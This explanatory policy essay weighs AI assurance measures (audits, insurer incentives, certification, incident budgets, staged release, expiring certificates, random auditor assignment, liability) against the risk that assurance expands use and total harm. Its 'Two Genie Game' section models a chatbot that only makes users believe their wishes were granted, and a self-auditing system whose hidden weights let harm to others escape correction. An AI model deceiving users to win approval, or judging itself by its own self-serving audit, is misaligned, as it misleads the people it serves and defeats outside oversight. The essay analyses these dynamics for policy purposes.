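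Neither the surveys nor the UK roadmap estimates the effect of assurance on total AI use, and applying the break-even test to an audit requires that estimate. A software company could measure the effect on its own product by showing an audit certificate to a random half of its customers. It would need to record how much each group used the product, what each group used it for, and how many planted errors each group caught.

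A certificate could make users less careful about catching errors. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 answers and users catch 60% of them, so 4 get through. An audit leads the developer to cut the errors to 7, but users now trust the system more and catch only 40%. The number that get through rises to 4.2, and total harm increases even if nobody uses the system more often.

There is some evidence that people get worse at work they share with AI. Bauer cites a 2025 study in which experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after routinely working with AI. But the study covered only AI assistance, so it cannot show whether a certificate would make the problem worse.

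Bauer proposes two studies of insurance but has not run either. One would compare the jobs that professional firms guarantee before and after the 2026 exclusions. The other would ask business buyers to choose between offers that differ in price, how much the supplier would pay if something went wrong, and how closely the insurer had inspected the supplier. This would help show whether buyers value inspection, although stated choices can differ from real purchases.

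### A system that passes its own audit

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models how a system with a good audit record could win a market and still do harm. Two genies in a village represent competing AI systems. Westly, an extreme version of a chatbot trained for approval, only tries to make people believe that it has granted their wishes. Eastly considers the harm a wish might do, and may change or refuse the wish.

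Villagers hear about one another's experiences. When a villager compares genies with someone who uses the other one, the chance of switching is

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much better the other genie seems and β is how strongly villagers respond to the difference. If the two seem equally good, the chance is 50%. If βd is 2, it is 88%. As more people use Eastly, villagers find it easier to see through Westly's exaggerations, so Eastly seems better by comparison. Beyond a tipping point, Eastly very probably takes over the whole village.

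Eastly audits itself by estimating how much harm each option would do through greed, ego, aggression and deceit. It weights each kind of harm and picks the option with the lowest total. It can always refuse a wish or grant it exactly as asked, so its choice is never worse than either by its own score.

The villagers may weight the harms differently from the audit. In a simplified example, suppose Eastly's choice does 2 units less harm through deceit than Westly's would, but 5 units more through greed. If the audit weights deceit at 0.9 and greed at 0.1, the audit result is an improvement of 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. If the villagers weight each at 0.5, they are worse off by 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. With these figures, the villagers are worse off whenever greed deserves more than about 29% of the total weight. The person who made the wish may still be delighted, because the harm falls mostly on other people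 and takes time to appear.

Such a harmful Eastly can win only if it is much more useful to each villager than Westly. In the four versions Lewis-Sandy calculated, the minimum advantage ranged from 79% to 85% of the most that Westly could exaggerate its own value. The basic model assumes that Eastly is no more useful than Westly to the person making the wish, so the dangerous case is outside the conditions the paper treats as normal. This case is easier to imagine in real markets, where an audited AI system may also be the most capable one on sale.

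Once everyone uses Eastly, people stop making the comparisons with Westly that led them to switch. Anyone who tries an alternative is likely to drift back to Eastly, and nothing in the model can correct the audit's weights. A real community has regulators, journalists and courts, so such dominance need not be permanent. The model also concerns self-audits, and an outside auditor with different priorities might notice the harm, though probably not if the auditor only checks a company against its own internal standards.

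### An insurer with no reason to look

In principle, an insurer makes a good auditor because it loses money when its customers cause harm. Bauer's model explains why it may not audit them. The customers in the model are professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and accountants. Only some have kept staff who can catch the AI's mistakes, and clients cannot tell which firms have. A firm can try to prove its skill by promising to pay damages if an error gets through, because the promise costs less for a firm that lets fewer errors through.

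Insurance weakens this signal. Suppose a firm passes 90% of its promise to an insurer that charges everyone the same premium. It can afford to promise ten times as much, but only a tenth of the cost now depends on whether its staff are any good. In the model, the range of jobs for which the promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones is proportional to

W + 1.25qK,

where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, and q is the chance that an inspection reveals the firm's true skill. The 1.25 reflects the insurer's 25% markup. If W is 1.2 and K is 1.8, the result is 3.45 with perfect inspection and 1.2 with none. Without inspection, it stays at 1.2 however much capital the insurer adds.

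The insurer has no financial reason to inspect. In Bauer's illustrative figures, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. Skilled firms catch about 84% of failures, while unskilled firms catch 17%. For each $1 million of coverage, the insurer can expect to pay about $24,000 per job done by a skilled firm.

| How the insurer sets the premium | Premium for a skilled firm | Insurer's margin |
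|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole profession, no inspection | $93,000 | $68,000 |
| Firm's own risk, after a perfect inspection | $30,000 | $6,000 |

Under class-wide premiums, inspection would therefore cost the insurer about $62,000 of margin, plus the expense of the inspection itself. Bauer shows that an insurer acting alone would choose no monitoring. It would also choose none if it based its premiums only on firms that make such promises, which in the model are all skilled. The premium would then already be about $30,000, so inspection would add a cost without adding revenue.

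A competitor could try to attract skilled firms by inspecting them and charging less than $93,000. Bauer expects competition to push class-wide premiums towards the lower price, but an insurer charging that price still gains nothing by inspecting. Inspection would benefit the firms and their clients, and Bauer suggests requiring insurers to disclose how carefully they inspect so that firms could pay for a more thorough inspection. The ideal amount of inspection may still be small. In the illustrative case, inspections are so expensive that the level best for everyone together gives only an 8% chance of discovering a firm's true skill.

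Insurance can also make firms less careful. A firm that passes on more of its risk gains less from keeping staff who can catch the AI's errors. In Bauer's example, the incentive to keep these staff weakens about eleven times as fast under class-wide premiums without inspection as under full inspection. More insurance could then lead to more AI use and less human checking.

### What a certificate would have to measure

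Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification to reward companies for safety and for benefits that outsiders can verify. They compared ten existing schemes and frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, scored strongly as a signal that buyers could use.

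The proposed certificate would let buyers compare systems. An organisation with no conflict of interest with the AI industry would award it, based on tests of the model and on how each system performs in real use. Certificates would have several tiers, as green-building ratings do, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit, such as better health or fairer access to services. The paper predicts that buyers will drive adoption of the scheme. No law required SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, but it became effectively compulsory for many suppliers after large customers began to insist on it.

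One objection is that companies don't yet have the measurements such a certificate needs. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already produce safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have. But the researchers also complain that current evidence focuses too much on models and too little on what happens to people. An entry-level certificate might therefore attract customers while relying on evidence the researchers consider inadequate.

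Another objection is that law has more legitimacy than a voluntary scheme. The paper accepts that regulation should set the minimum, but argues that certification can influence companies while legislators catch up.

Evidence about outcomes would be better than test scores, but to estimate total harm a certifier would also have to count uses and find out what they replaced. Suppose a certified medical chatbot causes 20 injuries in one year and 30 in the next, while its consultations double from 100,000 to 200,000. The risk per consultation has fallen by a quarter. Whether the ten extra injuries were worth it depends on how much the new patients gained, and on whether they would otherwise have seen a doctor, used a worse chatbot or gone without advice.

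## Policies that would make assurance lower total harm

Once an AI system has passed its safety checks, its developer can usually expand its use as far as demand allows. The added use can then cause as much harm as the checks prevent, even if no one breaks a rule. Some policies would limit this expansion or make developers pay for it, and others would make the assurance more reliable.

### Safety budgets that tighten as use grows

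A safety budget limits the number of serious incidents in a year, however much the system is used. If the budget is B incidents and the system performs N tasks a year, the highest acceptable rate is B/N incidents per task. With a budget of ten incidents, a system that performs one million tasks a year can have at most one incident per 100,000 tasks. If use grows to ten million tasks, the rate has to fall to one per million. The 1997 target for American airlines similarly required the accident rate to fall by more than enough to offset expected traffic growth.

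Numerical risk limits do not always limit total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per nuclear plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A country could double its number of plants, and its total risk, without any plant exceeding either limit. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. They also often judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If each new release raises that baseline, every company can report a small increase while total risk keeps rising.

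Anterola, Ball and colleagues propose a method that could support a budget for AI misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They multiply the yearly number of attacks of each type by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the results with and without AI. For cyberattacks, they start with an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers more countries and includes spending on defence. Still, a budget based on reported losses alone would badly understate the problem. Many of the paper's other inputs are illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to support any number.

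Regulators can set a budget for everyday harms even when the count is incomplete. If 32% of AI incidents went unreported, as with human drivers' injury crashes, a regulator should treat a budget of ten as used up after about seven reports. If the unreported share is unknown, two independent lists of incidents can help estimate it. Suppose a developer's logs contain 40 incidents, hospital records contain 30, and 12 appear in both. The developer logged 12 of the hospitals' 30 incidents, or 40%, which suggests that its 40 logged incidents are about 40% of a true total of 100. This estimate works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. *CENTRY* proposes re-estimating how much of a risk budget a system has used as new data arrive.

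A developer with a strict incident budget has a reason not to look for incidents, so someone else needs to check its count. The penalty for hiding an incident must also be larger than the penalty for having one.

Separate budgets for each company would also let the total grow. If each company were allowed ten incidents, ten developers with a million tasks each could cause 100, while a single developer with ten million tasks could cause only ten. A cap on the whole industry avoids this, and companies could trade shares of it. Factories in Surat, India, trade permits to emit particles. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that plants in the first phase, chosen at random from 344 factories, cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to plants under the ordinary rules. Monitors on the factories send live readings to the regulator. AI developers can count tasks as easily,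 but incidents are harder to count because many of the harms happen to people the developers never hear from.

### Staged release and withdrawal triggers

In a staged release, the developer limits use at each stage and expands it only if the safety record is good enough. This addresses the problem of developers using evidence from a small trial to justify a very large deployment.

A system's record also determines how fast its deployment can safely expand. Completing n tasks without a serious incident rules out only incident rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the next stage has k times as many tasks, it could still cause up to 3k incidents on average. To stay within a limit of ten, each stage should be no more than about 3.3 times as large as the last. Growing from 10,000 tasks to ten million would then take six stages. Tenfold steps would reduce that to three, but each could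 cause up to 30 incidents on average.

This calculation assumes that the next users resemble the previous ones, which was not true when Anthropic expanded access from vetted organisations to the public. Anterola and colleagues suggest giving each type of release an exposure multiplier. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1 and restricted access as less than 1. A model that anyone can download may count as more than 1, because people can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The evidence for these multipliers is the weakest part of their model.

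The developer should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the system. Suppose the permitted rate implies an average of ten incidents in a stage, and the developer will suspend the system at 16. This rule would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if the system met the permitted rate, and would catch a system with double that rate about 84% of the time. Such a rule might have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. This kind of rule would not help with a catastrophe that must not happen even once, and the developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

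Many AI companies have promised something similar. METR compared twelve company safety policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development (cited in Anterola et al.). But the companies can rewrite these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that lets the company raise its danger threshold with its own board's approval. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for cyber risk, yet the company restricted Mythos because of cyber risk two months later. A trigger is more credible if a regulator can enforce it, or if customers can enforce it through a contract.

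The main drawback of staged deployment is that useful systems spread more slowly, and businesses may hesitate to rely on one that could be withdrawn suddenly. Developers can reduce the disruption by keeping an older model ready as a replacement. Staging has little value, however, if the harm takes longer to appear than each stage lasts.

### Certificates that expire

A safety certificate can remain valid after the evidence behind it is out of date. Regulators can reduce this problem by giving certificates an expiry date and by withdrawing them when incident reports show that a system has become unsafe.

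Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, certificates for high-risk AI systems expire and can be withdrawn. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and four years for systems used in other sensitive areas. At present the four-year limit matters only for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, because other sensitive uses, such as hiring, need no outside certificate. The assessor must re-examine a system before extending its certificate. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time, the assessor must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

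Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them up to 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and the authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes early detection of risks as one purpose of these reports.

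None of this is fully working yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The monitoring and incident duties cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they will start on those dates. The regulation also dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Separate rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

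The delay happened partly because technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The July regulation also puts almost no limits on the growth of older systems. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling it with no new obligations, unless the design changes significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Otherwise, a company could sell its first copy in November 2027 and a million more of the same design in 2028 without triggering the monitoring or incident duties. A certificate that lapsed when use exceeded what the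 evidence covered would close this gap.

American states have concentrated on audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by a campaign group in October 2026, describes the new laws:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication. They must also publish a report before deploying a new or modified model. |
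| California | Sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and a state registry. Nobody may offer AI audits without registering. |
| Virginia | Orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. |

California and New York also require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which they define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. As the Transparency Coalition and Anterola and colleagues describe them, none of these laws ties an audit to how much an AI system is used.

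Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. This objection is strongest where standards are missing, because a company then pays for a reassessment that may reveal little. It is weaker against requiring incident reports, which would still show regulators where systems had failed.

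### Auditors whom the company does not choose

Even a certificate that expires is worth little if the company can hire a lenient auditor. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

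Since 1996, Gujarat had required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant chose and paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

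1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

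Under the old system, independent checks found that about 56% of pollution readings were within the legal limit, but auditors reported almost 85%. They falsely passed 29% of all readings, often with figures just below the limit. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

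Plants in the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old system, a reduction that J-PAL puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The volume of waste water stayed the same, so lower concentrations meant less water pollution in total. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

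The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the plant's power disconnected over 70% of the time when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they cannot separate the effects. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither companies nor officials choose the auditor.

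The same approach would be harder to apply to AI. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors intend. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and probably far fewer organisations could audit a leading AI developer. Developers may also object to sharing secrets with an auditor they did not pick. A regulator could address this by assigning only accredited firms with strict duties of confidentiality. Unlike the White House Accord, this would still take the choice of auditor away from companies. Random assignment would achieve little if only one or two firms were qualified, or if nobody acted on a bad report. Even an honest audit would not control total harm by itself, because it could attract customers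 to the AI system.

### Liability and premiums that rise with use

Even with audits, the developer keeps the profits from growth while other people bear much of the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. If a serious incident costs its victims $200,000 and happens once in 100,000 tasks, the expected cost is $2 a task. A developer would expect to pay $2 million for a million tasks a year and $20 million for ten million. If it also cuts the incident rate to one in a million, the expected cost falls to 20 cents a task, or $2 million for ten million tasks.

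An insurer could charge for each task in the same way. With a flat yearly premium, nine million extra tasks would add nothing to the developer's insurance bill until it renewed the policy. Charging per task would also be more flexible than a fixed cap, because a developer could still expand when the extra use was worth more to customers than the harm it caused.

The support for this comes mainly from economic theory, such as Shavell's argument that people drive too much if they have to pay only for accidents caused by their carelessness. Liability works less well when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular system, as with many frauds. Insurance can weaken liability further because insurers may have no financial reason to inspect their customers, as Bauer's model suggests.

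Some losses are also too large for any company to pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year, and other people bear the remaining 95%. Insurance would hardly change this, because dedicated AI policies cover at most tens of millions of dollars.

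A government could collect the full $100 million in advance through a charge on each use. But it would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and if the true chance were 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the charge would be ten times too low. For losses this large, liability can only supplement limits on release.

### Safety work that does not unlock a riskier system

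People who fund or carry out safety research can also reduce the problem by choosing what to work on. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends doing more to make systems safer if they are due for release anyway, and less for more powerful systems that developers are holding back, because making those safer could lead developers to release them.

Trammell points out a reason to do the opposite. Developers already put a lot of safety work into systems close to release, so outside help may only replace work they would have done themselves. The advice would also be wrong if a rival would release the powerful system anyway, because neglecting its safety would only make the release more dangerous.

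Companies could also publish how much risk remains, which a commenter on Trammell's post suggested as a remedy for hollow assurance. A useful report would give the amount of use, the number of serious incidents, an estimate of how many went unnoticed, and how often the safeguards failed. Company policies fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one policy 10% on how well it showed that safeguards would keep the remaining risk within acceptable limits, partly because the company had not defined deploying "in a safe manner".

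Publication costs little, but details of a safeguard's weaknesses could help attackers, so some of them would have to go only to regulators. Publication also has less effect on users who do not bear the harm, and publishing the wrong measure can mislead people for decades, as the official cigarette tar figures did.

### When limits backfire

Limiting use can prevent benefits as well as harm. Suppose a fixed budget for injury crashes had stopped Waymo from driving another 10 million miles. If people had driven all those miles instead, there would have been about 31 more injury crashes. If only 54% of the miles had replaced other driving, as in the Denver study of ride-hailing, there would have been about 14 more. This is a decisive objection to a budget that ignores what the new use replaces. A regulator could subtract the injuries prevented, but would need a reliable estimate of them. It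 is a weaker objection to limits on catastrophic risk, because society can make up for many delays but not for an irreversible disaster.

Limits may also push people towards less safe systems. Suppose a certified system causes 2 injuries per million uses and an uncertified rival causes 10. If a regulator caps the certified system, total injuries rise if more than 20% of the blocked uses move to the rival. Applying the same limits to all suppliers would prevent this, as would rules that cover developers and deployers together. But a national regulator has little control over a foreign model that people run on their own computers. If such a model is nearly as useful and much less safe, capping the domestic system is probably a mistake.

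Finally, the fixed costs of assurance favour large companies. A $1 million audit adds $1 per task for a developer with a million tasks, but only 10 cents for one with ten million. The EU has tried to ease this burden by extending simplified quality-management rules to all small and medium-sized companies. Lighter rules make sense while a system has few users and limited abilities, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. This advantage for large companies would be reason enough to reject a measure if it drove out safer competitors or made one developer so dominant that regulators could not realistically suspend its system.
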